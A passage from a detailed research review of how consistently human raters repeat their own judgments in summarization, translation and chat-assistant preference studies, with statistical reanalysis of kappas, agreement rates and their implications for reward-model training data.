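| G | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.975 |
| D | 0.866 | 0.875 | 0.970 |
| H | 0.783 | 0.808 | 0.935 |
| A | 0.801 | 0.750 | 0.931 |
| F | 0.647 | 0.720 | 0.872 |
| E | 0.519 | 0.711 | 0.909 |
| C | 0.641 | 0.490 | 0.886 |

The assessors differ widely. For responsiveness, the 95% range, by a standard approximation, is about 0.27 to 0.66 for assessor C and 0.89 to 0.96 for assessor G, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them, though it could easily explain the gap between E and F.

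Owczarzak and colleagues suggest that readability is a vaguer quality than responsiveness, because assessors score both in the same way but were less consistent on readability. The difference is modest, with an average alpha of 0.73 for readability and 0.76 for responsiveness. Assessors A and C were more consistent on readability than on responsiveness.

An alpha for single scores isn't a rate of repeated preferences, but a simple model connects them. Suppose an assessor's scores follow a bell curve, alpha equals the correlation between the first and second scores, and errors on different summaries are independent. If the assessor scores two randomly chosen summaries in two separate rounds, both rounds favour the same summary with probability

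½ + arcsin(alpha)/π.

For responsiveness, this gives 66% for assessor C and 88% for assessor G. For readability, the range is 67% to 83%.

These percentages are estimates, since no assessor made the choices. They also ignore ties, which are common when people score in whole numbers. The alphas pool summaries from many topics, so if scores vary less within a topic than across topics, the model overstates how often an assessor would repeat a preference between two summaries of the same documents. The alphas could also be inflated if assessors remembered their first scores, and Owczarzak and colleagues do not report how much time passed between the two scorings.

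### How the pyramid score can hide a change

The pyramid score had the highest alphas, partly because of how it works. Annotators first divide several human-written summaries of the same documents into content units, each expressing one piece of information. A unit's weight is the number of human summaries that contain it. In an example from Nenkova and colleagues, six people summarized a case of industrial espionage. All six mentioned that the executive Lopez had left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that unit has a weight of 6. Only three gave the date, so its weight is 3.

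The assessor then marks the units that appear in a system's summary. The score is their total weight divided by the highest total possible for a summary of a given size, so different selections can produce the same score. For example, an assessor might find a unit with a weight of 4 in the first copy of a summary, then miss it in the second copy and mark two units with a weight of 2. The scores would match even though the assessor judged all three units differently.

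Owczarzak and colleagues looked for such changes with a second test. Software collected the text that an assessor had matched to content units in the other summaries on a topic, then scored the summary being tested by searching it for the same text. If this score was higher than the assessor's own, the assessor had either missed a match in that summary or marked one by accident in another. The method suited the systems of the time because they tended to copy whole sentences.

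The results mostly followed the order in the table. One exception was Assessor A, who was among the most consistent on readability but not very good at selecting the same content units each time.

### Why inconsistent assessors hardly changed the ranking

Owczarzak and colleagues also removed the topics judged by the least consistent assessor on each measure and ranked the systems again, then did the same for the two least consistent assessors. The new system scores correlated with the originals at 0.987 to 0.996, and the new rankings correlated with the original rankings at 0.943 to 0.988.

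The main reason is that a system's final score is its mean over about 45 topics, which reduces the effect of random errors. If an assessor's random errors have a standard deviation of 1 point on each summary, their effect on the mean has a standard deviation of only 0.15 points. An assessor who is consistently strict also does little harm, because the same assessor judges every system on a topic.

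*The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation* (Harman and Over, 2004) found a similar effect with different judges. In 2002, three extra judges scored each summary for six sets of documents against the same model summary. For 50-word summaries, the highest and lowest of the three scores differed by 48% on average. But the judges' average scores for the systems correlated with each other at 0.72 to 0.84, even with only six document sets.

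However, some of the stability that Owczarzak and colleagues found arises because the new scores use most of the same data as the old ones. If each of the seven assessors judged an equal share of the topics and every score were pure noise, the expected correlation between old and new scores would still be about 0.93 after removing one assessor and about 0.85 after removing two. The observed correlations between system scores are clearly higher, so the rankings contain real information. But because of the overlap, even a correlation of 0.99 doesn't show that a fresh round of judging would reproduce the ranking so closely.

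Inconsistent scoring can affect individual judgments even when system rankings stay stable. Owczarzak and colleagues compared the assessors' scores for single summaries with ROUGE-2, an automatic measure that counts the word pairs a summary shares with human-written ones. When they removed the least consistent assessor, the average correlation rose from 0.579 to 0.626 for readability and from 0.771 to 0.828 for the pyramid score. They also trained an automatic scoring program without the topics scored by the least consistent assessors. Its scores then matched human scores better in most cases, though none of the gains was statistically significant. A reward model also learns from individual judgments, so stable system rankings do not guarantee that its training data are reliable.

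### Choices between summaries as training data

In two projects, in 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI used people's choices between summaries to train language models, an early form of the method developers later applied to chat assistants. Both projects measured how often different people agreed, but neither project's account of how it collected and checked the data describes a test in which a labeler judged the same set of summaries twice.

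In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers a Reddit post with four summaries and asked them to pick the best one. Two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. The researchers sent 5% of their questions to five different labelers, and two of them later answered 100 of these questions. For the Reddit summaries, two labelers agreed 46% of the time, a researcher and a labeler 38%, and two researchers 61%. These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but this appears to be the figure for two labelers.

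The researchers found the task hard to do consistently. Each summary tended to have some flaw, so a labeler had to decide whether, for example, an omission was worse than an awkward sentence. In an earlier version, labelers rated each text from 1 to 10, and their ratings drifted as they adjusted to the model's changing output. Ziegler and colleagues give no figures for this drift, but it is a reason to be cautious about comparing scores collected far apart in time.

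Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, switched to pairs of summaries and worked more closely with their labelers, training them on examples, answering their questions in a shared chat room and dismissing the weakest performers. Labelers used a nine-point scale to show which summary they preferred and how confident they were. The agreement figures ignore confidence. Those between labelers and researchers also exclude any comparison on which either person was indifferent, which raises the percentages.

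| Who judged the pair | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two labelers, across the training data | 72% |
| A labeler and a researcher, across the training data (estimate) | 73% ± 3 |
| A labeler and a researcher, on summaries from one model | 77% ± 2 |
| Two researchers, on summaries from one model | 73% ± 4 |

Agreement between labelers and researchers depended heavily on the pair and the labeler. The least skilled labelers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same trained model. The most skilled labelers agreed with them about 85% of the time when one summary came from a weaker model and the other from the person who wrote the post. Two researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. Discussion may have alerted them to details they had missed,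 or one may have persuaded the other.

The two projects' raw percentages are not comparable, because a random choice between two summaries matches half the time. Corrected for chance, agreement between labelers was 0.28 in 2019 and 0.44 in 2020, while agreement between researchers barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.46. This difference would be expected if training and selection had improved the labelers' work, although the two projects used different summaries.

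Stiennon and colleagues monitored their labelers over time. Most batches included comparisons between one fixed model's summaries and human-written ones. The rate at which labelers preferred each kind stayed roughly constant, which is evidence against a general shift in standards but reveals little about how often a labeler would give the same answer twice. If labelers changed their answers on 40 of 100 pairs, 20 in each direction, the overall rate would stay the same.

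As with the translation judges, agreement between raters sets a rough lower limit on average self-agreement. For the 2020 training data, that limit is 72%. If raters' inconsistency with their own earlier answers accounted for the same share of disagreement as in the translation competitions, self-agreement would be about 79% to 81%. This is a guess based on another task, and nobody has tested it.

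The 2020 data also include pairs that many people judged. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give one example on which 22 annotators split 11 to 11 and another on which all 22 chose the same summary. They call these judgments "repetitions", but the judgments came from different annotators, so the even split could reflect either opposing preferences or indecision.

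### Summary comparisons since 2023

The closest known check from 2023 to 2026 is in *FABLES* (2024), a study of book summaries written by language models. Annotators who had read a book labeled claims from five summaries of it as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. For five randomly chosen books, the researchers looked for claims in the first and last summaries that had the same meaning. They found 46 matching pairs, and the annotators had given both claims in each pair the same label.

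This is an indirect repeat, closest to the similar-prompts design, because the wording differed and the annotators judged facts instead of choosing between texts. It was also an easy test. Most claims were faithful, so at the average rates for the five models, two independent labels would match about 62% of the time. Claims that appear in two models' summaries are also likely to be about central events, which a reader remembers well. Even with a perfect result, a sample of 46 is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 6%.

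Other recent studies have used extra judgments to consult more people. *SCURank* (2026) asked three annotators to compare each pair of summaries and took the majority choice. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026), two clinicians rated each of 292 pairs. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023) gave five raters different sets of up to 100 pairs, then resampled each rater's choices to estimate the uncertainty in the system ranking. Resampling can show how much a ranking might vary, but it cannot separate a rater's inconsistency from real differences between the pairs.

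Terminology can make a study look more relevant than it is. *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023) reports "intra-reader correlation," a term that suggests self-agreement, for ten physicians who compared pairs of summaries. The study presents the figure as evidence of reliability across readers, and its description of the experiment mentions no repeated pairs. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (2026), by Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, "test-retest reliability" refers to language models that score clinical summaries, not to human raters.

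## Chat assistants: the few studies that showed raters the same responses again

In at least two studies of AI assistants, raters chose again between the same two responses. They repeated their preference 68% of the time in one study and 94% in the other. None of the known summarization studies included this kind of repeat. The remaining repeated judgments of assistant responses were about something else, such as how similar two responses were or whether a single answer was correct.

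### Personalized answers, judged again after three days

The lower rate comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study of assistants that remember facts about their users. Participants from Prolific, an online platform for paid research tasks, used their ChatGPT accounts to compile a personal profile and a list of recent queries, and added events from the past month. For each query, software retrieved nine items from this record. One of three language models then answered the query twice, once with the items and once without. The participant saw both answers side by side and rated which they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

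Three days later, ten participants returned and judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden.

| First judgment | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If the 75 repeats were independent, the 95% range for the overall rate would be about 57% to 77%. They probably weren't, because each participant supplied seven or eight of them on average and some people are more consistent than others. If the participants' true rates varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, two repeats from the same person would have a correlation of about 0.1. The 75 repeats would then be as informative as about 45 independent ones, by the formula applied earlier to translation rankings, and the range would widen to 54% to 80%.

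The 15-point gap between how often people repeated strong and weak preferences could be due to chance. Its 95% range is −7 to 37 points, even if the repeats were independent. If people repeated both kinds equally often, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about one time in six. Strong preferences are plausibly more stable, but a study would need about 150 repeats of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference.

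Under the counting rule described earlier, the 24 changed answers include any ties on the second occasion, and the published breakdown doesn't separate these ties from reversals. For example, if 10 were ties, participants reversed their preference only 14 times and chose the same response in 51 of the 65 pairs (78%) on which they had a preference both times.

Kappa, which the study doesn't report, also depends on the missing breakdown. Assuming choices were split evenly between the two sides, kappa would be 0.36 if nobody called a tie the second time, as in the earlier example without ties. It would be 0.46 if 18% of the second answers were ties, the same share as in the main dataset. Both values are close to the lowest yearly average for translation ranking, 0.407 in 2012, though the translation figures include pairs that raters first judged as ties.

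Strong preferences made up 61% of the retested pairs but only about 43% of the preferences participants stated in the main dataset (291 of 673). If strong preferences had been as common in the retest as in the main dataset, the two rates in the table would average about 65%.

The pairs were not typical of chat data either. An automatic evaluator had narrowed each participant's 100 candidate pairs to the 15 whose answers differed most because of the personal information. This screening could have raised or lowered self-agreement. It removed nearly identical answers, between which a rater's choice is close to random. But the same model wrote both answers in each remaining pair, and they differed largely in how they used personal details, which is partly a matter of taste. Each participant judged answers to their own queries, so there is no inter-rater figure for comparison.

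### What the researchers did with weak preferences

Because participants repeated weak preferences less often, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 strong ones, a decision they based on 29 repeats. Under the simple error model from the first section, someone who repeats 58.6% of their weak preferences gives their settled answer about 71% of the time, compared with about 85% for strong preferences. By Lee's rule of thumb, nearly three weak judgments are worth one strong judgment, so a developer could give weak judgments less weight instead of discarding them.

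The paper describes the reward model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the raters' 73.9% self-agreement on strong preferences. However, a model's accuracy could exceed self-agreement, because researchers compare its prediction with one human judgment, while self-agreement compares two judgments, either of which could be a slip. If slips are equally likely on every pair, a model that always predicted the answer raters usually give would match about 85% of judgments. If raters are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the limit is 73.9%. The reward model could therefore be close to the limit or about 12 points below it. The 73.9% figure comes from 46 repeats and has a 95% range of about 60% to 84%.

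### Votes on scientific answers, repeated after two weeks

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the study with the higher rate, describes a website where researchers submit questions about scientific literature, read answers from two randomly chosen models and vote for the better one. They can also vote "tie" or "both bad". The first 102 voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training.

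To check the votes, Zhao and colleagues randomly selected 100 questions from each of four fields, along with both answers to each question. The original voters judged these pairs again at least two weeks later. A second expert with a similar background also judged each pair. The table shows the percentage of judgments that matched, followed by a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for those that nearly matched.

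| Field | Same expert, asked twice | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 94% (0.91) | 82% (0.76) |
| Healthcare | 91% (0.89) | 87% (0.82) |
| Humanities and social sciences | 96% (0.94) | 78% (0.70) |
| Engineering | 93% (0.91) | 82% (0.75) |
| Average | 94% (0.91) | 82% (0.76) |

With 400 independent repeats, the 95% range for the average is about 91% to 96%, so sampling error can't explain the difference from the 68% in the memory study. The treatment of ties can't explain it either. Dropping ties would raise the memory study's figure to 94% only if 21 of its 24 changed answers were ties. Ties would then make up 28% of all second answers, well above the 18% in the main dataset, even though the memory study's participants had already stated a preference on every pair.

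Part of the explanation may be that the two answers came from different models. The ratings on the site's leaderboard imply that the top model would win about 86% of contests against the bottom one. Most contests are closer. With a more typical gap of 100 rating points, the higher-rated model would win 64% of the time.

The voters' reasons for choosing an answer may matter more. They tended to favour answers whose citations supported their claims and to reject those with irrelevant or contradictory citations. A researcher who checks the same citations twice should usually reach the same verdict, whereas how much personal advice someone wants may vary. But voters also favoured longer answers, and a consistent bias like that also raises self-agreement. The voters' training and expertise may have contributed too.

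Most of the disagreement between experts in this study comes from lasting differences between them. On average, experts changed 6.5% of their own votes, while two experts disagreed on 17.8% of pairs. The first figure is a little over a third of the second, compared with two thirds to three quarters in the translation competitions. In the humanities and social sciences, experts changed only 4% of their own votes but disagreed with each other on 22% of pairs, which fits the category of settled but differing perspectives in Abercrombie and colleagues' grid. In healthcare, the figures were 9% and 13%. With 100 pairs per field, though, the difference between 4% and 9% could be due to chance.

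An average of 94% is surprisingly high if many votes are close calls. Three members of the research team reviewed 133 votes from the wider community of users. They considered 9% of the votes wrong and thought a different vote would also have been justifiable in another 17%. If the experts faced the same share of close calls and settled each by a coin toss, they would agree with themselves at most about 91% of the time on average. They may have faced fewer close calls, settled them the same way each time or remembered their first vote.

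A different kind of experiment suggests that raters can have poor memory of their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers secretly replaced the response a participant had chosen with the one they had rejected. Each of the 50 participants faced four swaps, and 39 of them missed all four. Participants judged each pair only once, so the experiment provides no rate of self-agreement.

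The descriptions of the two preference retests do not mention whether each response stayed on the same side of the screen, so position bias may have raised both rates.

### Other repeated comparisons

Qiu and colleagues did reverse the order in the similarity study described earlier. One day after rating overall similarity, the same eight annotators separately rated similarity of meaning and of form (structure, layout and style), again with three repeats each.

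| Similarity rated | Exactly the same rating | Average change on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 (67%) | 0.33 |
| Form | 18 of 24 (75%) | 0.25 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 (79%) | 0.21 |

Each question had only 24 repeats, so the differences between these rates could easily be due to chance. But annotators clearly agreed more with their own earlier ratings than with each other's. None of the 72 repeated ratings changed by more than one point, while two annotators' ratings of the same pair differed by more than one point in 16% to 22% of comparisons.

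Reversing the order is a weaker test for similarity ratings than for preferences, because a similarity rating doesn't favor either item. The interval was also short enough that many annotators could have remembered their first rating. They completed both rounds in about an hour, or roughly 43 seconds per pair, so the minimum of 12 intervening pairs took about nine minutes.

In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) asked ten people which of five possible robot actions they would prefer in 1,800 scenes. They showed each participant 20 scenes a second time without telling them, and gave more weight in the overall scores to participants who were more consistent.

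This task is related to choosing between chat responses, but its options are robot actions. Luck would also noticeably affect the weights when the set of repeats is small. If a participant's true repeat rate is 70%, their measured rate over 20 repeats would fall below 60% or above 80% about one time in five.

### Single answers rated twice

Two studies provide indirect repeats, in which experts rated single answers again.

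For *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to rate answers to patients' questions, some written by doctors and others by language models. Under a coarse scheme, the physicians rated how far they agreed that a whole answer was correct, relevant to the question and clear about risks. Under a fine scheme, they rated the same qualities for one highlighted sentence at a time, up to six per answer.

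At the end of the study, each physician used both schemes again on six answers they had rated at the beginning. The study doesn't give the time between the two ratings, but its average rating times imply that each physician did at least 14 hours of rating in total. The researchers merged the five-point ratings into "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" before comparing them.

| Quality rated | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
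|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 97.2% | 86.4% |
| Relevance | 86.1% | 63.9% |
| Communication of risks | 47.2% | 66.7% |

The percentages for whole answers correspond to 35, 31 and 17 matches out of 36. Bologna and colleagues consider the sample too small to show which scheme makes physicians more consistent. For example, the fine scheme's 19-point advantage on risks could be due to chance.

The 50-point difference between correctness and risks under the coarse scheme is much larger and unlikely to be due to chance. For risks, the 95% range is about 32% to 63%, so physicians may have matched their earlier ratings no more often than someone picking among the three categories at random. The researchers suggest that risks are hard to judge because a physician must consider what the answer should have included. A physician may think of different omissions on different occasions.

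The 97% for correctness is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because the physicians considered most answers correct. If they rated 90% of answers correct, at least 81% of repeats would match by chance alone.

Under the fine scheme, physicians appear to have agreed with each other about correctness more often than they agreed with themselves. The kappa between physicians was 0.90, which implies that two physicians gave the same rating to about 93% of sentences, but individual physicians matched their own ratings only 86% of the time. As with the similar reversal for German–English translation in 2014, the small set of repeated answers may have been unusually difficult. The physicians' standards may also have shifted during the study.

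The second study concerns a drug discovery assistant at the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) asked five researchers in AI for chemistry to rate the assistant's answers on four qualities: completeness, relevance, clarity of structure and whether the assistant stayed within its intended role. The raters chose one of three labels for each quality.

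The researchers rated 35 answers, five of which were duplicates. They gave duplicates the same label 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. The average weighted kappa between different raters was 0.59.

The five raters reread only 25 answers between them and gave each one four labels, for a total of 100 repeated labels. If the four labels for an answer changed independently, a rater would repeat all four for only 45% of answers. A comparison based on total scores could therefore change even if most labels stayed the same. The raters could always see definitions of the four qualities and notes on what each answer should contain. People who compare ordinary chat responses rarely have that much guidance, so their judgments may vary more.

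The raters interpreted one definition very differently. When asked whether the assistant had done less than its role required, one rater said so for 1 of 30 answers and another for 13. Each rater could still have applied their own interpretation consistently.

Some people in the PRISM dataset also scored identical exchanges more than once. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports 44 cases in which these scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The analysis includes only cases with large differences, so it can't show how often people's scores stayed the same.

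### The repeat studies compared

Only the first two rows in this table measure whether raters preferred the same response again.

| Study | Design | Raters | Repeats | Interval | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Identical repeat (sides not stated) | 10 assistant users | 75 pairs | 3 days | 68% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Identical repeat (sides not stated) | Researchers from a group of 102 | 400 pairs | At least 2 weeks | 94%; weighted kappa 0.91 |
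| Qiu and colleagues | Identical repeat, order reversed; similarity ratings | 8 annotators | 24 for each question | At least 12 other pairs | 67% to 79% exact; 100% within one point |
| Bologna and colleagues | One text scored twice | 6 physicians | 6 answers per physician | Start to end of the study | 47% to 97% for whole answers; 64% to 86% by sentence |
| Granqvist and colleagues | One text scored twice | 5 researchers | 5 answers per rater, 4 labels each | Within a set of 35 answers | 82%; weighted kappa 0.69 |

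## Whether expert raters agree with themselves more than others do

In published comparisons, raters described as experts usually repeat their own answers more often than other raters do. In two comparisons that used the ranking task from the translation competitions, the gap was about 5 to 7 percentage points. The cause of the gap is harder to identify because "expert" can mean three things. Experts may know the subject, for example by reading both languages of a translation fluently. They may have training in the rating task, including practice with its scale and instructions. Or they may take more care than someone who clicks through the task for money.

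Careless answers tend to vary at random, so care should usually raise self-agreement. Training should raise it too, by giving raters a fixed way to weigh one kind of error against another. Knowledge can raise or lower self-agreement, since a translator may spot a mistake that settles the choice, or may notice faults in both texts and find the choice harder. Knowledge also doesn't make a vague question clearer, as with the physicians who repeated only 47% of their ratings of how well whole answers communicated risks.

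### Researchers and crowd workers in 2013

In the 2013 translation competition, researchers who had entered systems supplied about 280,000 pairwise comparisons, and 463 paid crowd workers supplied about 664,000. Bojar and colleagues report self-agreement kappas for each group.

| Language pair | Researchers | Crowd workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 0.547 | 0.242 | 0.305 |
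| English–German | 0.649 | 0.452 | 0.197 |
| English–French | 0.630 | 0.486 | 0.144 |
| English–Russian | 0.582 | 0.500 | 0.082 |
| English–Spanish | 0.468 | 0.492 | −0.024 |
| German–English | 0.643 | 0.515 | 0.128 |
| Spanish–English | 0.605 | 0.537 | 0.068 |
| French–English | 0.585 | 0.565 | 0.020 |
| Czech–English | 0.483 | 0.478 | 0.005 |
| Russian–English | 0.363 | 0.477 | −0.114 |
| Mean | 0.556 | 0.474 | 0.081 |

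If chance agreement was 0.36, as in the earlier examples, the mean kappas imply that researchers repeated their answers about 72% of the time and crowd workers about 66%. The crowd workers were more consistent for English–Spanish and Russian–English. Treating the ten language pairs as independent gives a 95% range for the average difference in kappa from just below 0 to 0.17, so the researchers' advantage is likely but not certain.

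Most of the advantage comes from translations out of English, where the average difference is 0.14, compared with 0.02 for translations into English. Mechanical Turk may have had too few workers who read the other languages well. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, report that earlier attempts to evaluate Czech there drew so few genuine responses that they considered it impossible to rely on the crowd for Czech. English–Czech also has the largest difference in the table, and without it the average falls to 0.06. A worker who takes a Czech job but can't read Czech can only guess, so it is hard to separate the effects of knowledge and care here.

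Bojar and colleagues did not know why the researchers gave more consistent opinions, but suggested that crowd workers might be rushing or that researchers might be judging systems they knew well. Familiarity would raise self-agreement without improving judgment. Graham and colleagues note that researchers slightly favour their own systems even when the software hides their names. A researcher who recognizes a system's style and favours it the first time will probably do so again.

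The crowd workers also disagreed with each other more than their inconsistency alone would explain. The average kappa between different raters was 0.397 for researchers and 0.255 for crowd workers, a gap of 0.14, while the gap in self-agreement was only 0.08. Some crowd workers therefore seem to have differed consistently in their standards or ability.

### How screening affects the comparison

The 2013 crowd figures come from workers who passed a check. After the researchers finished, the organizers selected pairs where the researchers who preferred one translation outnumbered those who preferred the other by at least six, and hid these pairs among the crowd workers' tasks. They rejected the work of anyone who judged at least ten of these control pairs and failed more than half of them.

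This requirement was easy to meet. Suppose a worker answers at random, choosing a tie 20% of the time and each translation 40% of the time. If a tie counts as a failure, the worker gets 40% of the controls right on average. Such a worker has a 37% chance of passing with 10 independent controls and an 18% chance with 30. Some careless workers probably remained in the data.

When the organizers raised the pass mark for Russian–English from 50% to 80% of controls, kappa between crowd workers rose from 0.234 to 0.395. At 90%, kappa fell to 0.336, with only 849 rankings left. They did not report how self-agreement changed. A stricter mark also selects workers who share the researchers' opinions, so the rise in kappa doesn't reflect care alone.

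Bentivogli, Federico and colleagues (2011), in *Getting Expert Quality from the Crowd for Machine Translation Evaluation*, had crowd workers repeat an expert evaluation of Arabic–English translations of tourist phrases. The three paid experts were bilingual and had practiced for three days. The 52 crowd workers had to stay above 70% accuracy on control items, where the correct answer was that a human translation won or tied. This rule removed 15% of the crowd's rankings.

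| | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with repeated comparisons | 3 | 9 |
| Repeated comparisons | 1,686 | 547 |
| Self-agreement | 84.6% | 77.5% |
| Self-agreement kappa | 0.770 | 0.663 |
| Kappa between raters | 0.532 | 0.450 |

The crowd workers spent about 33 seconds on each ranking, compared with 34 for the experts. A difference in care is therefore less likely to explain the gap, though time on the screen is only a rough sign of attention.

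The comparison favored the experts, because the evaluation campaign required its graders to prove highly consistent in practice and so partly selected for the quality being measured. The organizers also showed each expert about 100 complete rankings again. The crowdsourcing platform could not assign repeats this way, so crowd workers probably saw most repeated pairs among different translations, which makes it harder to give the same answer. With only three experts and nine crowd workers, one unusually consistent person could also shift either figure noticeably.

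Bentivogli and colleagues contrast their results with a crowd trial from the 2010 translation competition, which screened workers by their past approval records instead of using control items. The crowd workers' self-agreement kappa was 0.29 lower than that of the competition's usual judges, and still about 0.15 lower after the organizers removed bad workers. In their Arabic–English experiment, the gap was 0.11. The languages and texts differed, but the comparison suggests that careless workers in the other group can account for much of an "expert advantage".

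Graham and colleagues tried to identify careful workers without using experts. Workers scored translations one at a time, including repeats and damaged versions like those described earlier for direct assessment. Across four tasks, 191 of 503 workers passed the test on damaged translations, counting workers once per task. The repeat test then removed only two more.

A worker can pass the repeat test with low self-agreement because the test compares average scores. A worker who scored at random would usually pass, since random scores have about the same average on both occasions. A test at the usual 5% level should also remove about ten of 191 consistent workers by chance. Nearly all of the separation between careful and careless workers came from the damaged translations.

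### Translation students and researchers

Vela and van Genabith (2015), in *Re-assessing the WMT2013 Human Evaluation with Professional Translators Trainees*, tested the effect of translation knowledge more directly. They gave the 2013 English–German ranking task to translation students, most of them native speakers of German, and compared them with the researchers who had done the original task. Each participant received 200 source sentences, each with five machine translations, and 10% of the material was repeated.

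A pilot study gave the same 200 sentences to 25 students and a lecturer, and the main study gave each of 37 students a different sample. Many stopped early, so self-agreement could be calculated for only 17 people in the pilot (16 according to the paper's summary table) and 22 in the main study. Mean self-agreement (kappa) was 0.745 in the pilot and 0.772 in the main study, compared with 0.649 for the researchers.

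The pilot's kappas contain an error. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of the three answers, so it is lowest when the answers are equally common, at 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. The paper lists lower values for 10 of the 17 raters, which makes their kappas too high. For example, one rater repeated 52% of their answers and has a published kappa of 0.469, based on a chance agreement of 0.095. With chance agreement at 1/3, that kappa would be (0.520 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.28.

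Raising only the ten impossible chance values to 1/3 lowers the pilot's mean kappa from 0.745 to 0.70. The 0.70 figure is an upper limit, because the true chance values for those ten raters may be above 1/3.

The calculation probably used only the repeats on which a rater's two answers matched, which would make the three shares add up to the agreement rate instead of 1. The rater above had an agreement rate of 0.520, and the squares of three shares with that total add up to at least 0.090, just below the published 0.095. All 17 published values fit this explanation. Dividing each value by the square of the rater's agreement rate would correct it, provided that matching and non-matching answers had similar shares of ties and wins. The corrected values lie between 0.34 and 0.49, and the mean kappa becomes about 0.66, almost the same as the researchers' 0.649.

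The raw percentages avoid the problem. Students repeated 80% of their answers on average, with a 95% range of about 72% to 88%. The researchers' kappa implies about 78% if chance agreement was 0.36. Three students repeated every answer, but at least three of the 17 raters did not finish the set, so some of these perfect scores may come from very few repeats. Without the three perfect scores, the students' average is 76%. The main study's 0.772 is not broken down by rater, but it is probably also too high if it was calculated the same way.

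The researchers' figure is also uncertain. Only 12 of the 38 researchers ranked any sentence more than once, and those 12 repeated between 3 and 240 sentences each. The competition pooled all repeats, so the person with 240 counted about 80 times as much as the person with 3, whereas Vela and van Genabith weighted each student equally. The students also apparently saw the same five translations again, while the competition's software drew a new set at random each time. That difference alone could have made the students more consistent.

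The study therefore provides little evidence that training as a translator raises self-agreement on this task. Vela and van Genabith reached a similar conclusion from their uncorrected figures, which they did not consider very different from the researchers'. They argued that ranking with a human translation on the screen requires a good command of both languages but no specialized knowledge. Most of the students complained in informal comments that translations of similar quality were very hard to rank, which suggests that they took care.

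Students in the pilot agreed with themselves between 52% and 100% of the time. Individuals within one group differed far more than the two groups did, and the same was true of the summary assessors. An average for experts is therefore a poor guide to how consistent a particular expert will be.

### Other kinds of expertise

Professional annotators can be inconsistent even after years of practice with a rating method. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of marking errors in English–German translations. Professionals used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a detailed error-classification scheme they had experience with. Translators and bilingual speakers used a simpler method, highlighting errors and then giving an overall score from 0 to 100. Two months later, the same people annotated the same documents again.

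| Self-agreement | MQM professionals | Translators and bilingual speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of scores | 0.189 | 0.403 |
| Kendall correlation of scores | 0.207 | 0.149 |
| Found an error in the same segment again | 61.9% | 69.6% |

These repeats are indirect, because raters scored a single text twice instead of comparing the same pair twice. The professionals did worse on two of the three measures but better on the Kendall correlation, which is the closest to a preference because it depends on whether two translations keep the same order. The professionals also used a different method from the other raters, whose easier method could have hidden an advantage of training. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have skipped minor errors to save time, because MQM takes more work, which would mean that training did not guarantee care.

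Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, come closer to isolating the effect of subject knowledge. They asked 25 people to label AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten were experts in psychology or communication, and 15 were teachers, parents or adolescents. Everyone attended the same training and used the same definitions. Two experts and three non-experts labeled each dialogue.

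The annotators labeled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. They marked which of 20 influence techniques each dialogue contained. The agreement measure, a form of Krippendorff's alpha, gives partial credit for overlap. For example, if an annotator marked "flattery" and "liking" the first time and "flattery" and "labeling" the second time, the two answers would share one technique out of three.

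| Alpha | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement, first round against last | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| Between raters, first round | 0.383 | 0.290 |
| Between raters, last round | 0.405 | 0.286 |

Each group has one self-agreement value because the measure compares the two rounds with each other. The difference of 0.12 between the groups has a 95% range of about 0.04 to 0.20, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Knowledge of psychology or communication could plausibly explain it, but the groups also differed in age and occupation and may have differed in how carefully they worked. The task was also very different from choosing between two responses, since annotators selected labels from a long list of overlapping categories.

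### When a changed answer is an improvement

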